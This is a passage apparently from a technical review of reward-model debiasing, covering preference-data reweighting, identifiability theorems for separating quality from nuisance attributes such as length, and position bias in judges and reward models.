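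The benchmark's makers knew which answers were correct and rewrote each in several styles, so the benchmark provides both anchor labels and paired renderings. This information separates style from correctness, and reweighting applies it to ordinary preference data. One advantage of reweighting over editing the network is that each weight belongs to an identifiable training pair. When the three-part target damaged performance on safety questions that the model should answer, the researchers traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing them. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly on a Llama model.

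### Guarantees from representation learning

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that, under certain conditions, it is possible to identify the factors behind a text that are unrelated to a nuisance attribute. Their first theorem covers an attribute that the developer can measure, such as length. It assumes that hidden factors generate the text, that all of them could in principle be recovered from the text, and that changes in the attribute noticeably change the distribution of the factors related to it. The unrelated factors can then be recovered, up to a relabelling that loses no information.

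The theorem defines those remaining factors as the largest set statistically independent of the attribute. If better answers in a dataset tend to be longer, quality is not independent of length, and at least part of it falls outside the set. The guarantee is sound, but for length it covers only the part of quality unrelated to length, as residualisation does. A developer can assume that preference data meet the independence condition only if they already have reason to think that long answers are no better than short ones.

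The second theorem relies on differences between annotators instead of a measurement of the attribute. If each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some subset of the hidden factors, and the weights vary enough from person to person, then the factors that all annotators share are identifiable. These shared factors are the legitimate ones only if every annotator responds to every legitimate factor and no nuisance attribute influences every annotator. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that an irrelevant factor that everyone considers would be indistinguishable from a legitimate one.

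A widespread taste for length is such a factor. In theory, one annotator who was indifferent to length would satisfy the condition, but the developer could not tell from the votes whether such a person existed. The theorem also treats each annotator's reward as a number observed with some noise, whereas preference data contain only choices, often without a record of who made them. The approach is more promising for tastes that vary between people, such as a liking for jokes.

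The experiments test the first theorem's approach on attributes the researchers introduced deliberately. In one, they added "Yes, you are right" to answers so that the phrase was correlated with correctness in training, then changed the correlation in testing. The reward model trained with this approach had a worst accuracy of 63% across the test conditions, against 47% for an ordinary reward model of the same kind. In another, the task was to judge the sentiment of shoe reviews, and in the training data positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The worst accuracy was 60%, against 31% for the ordinary model. Neither experiment involved length, and in both the attribute was irrelevant by design.

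### Presentation order

None of the training losses above includes a position effect κ. Developers could fit one only with a record of the order in which each judge saw the answers. Without that record, they have to randomise the order when they collect the votes, so that position favours neither long nor short answers on average.

Evaluators of the trained policies use the same remedy. For the two-head model, Chen, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and showed human raters the two answers in random positions.

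A reward model can retain a different kind of position bias. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models multiple-choice questions and varied the position of the correct option. All five favoured some positions over others, with differences of 2% to 28%. Option order is part of the text, so it is an item-level covariate here, and randomising which answer the judge sees first would not remove its effect. A probe for position significantly reduced the variation in three of the five models.
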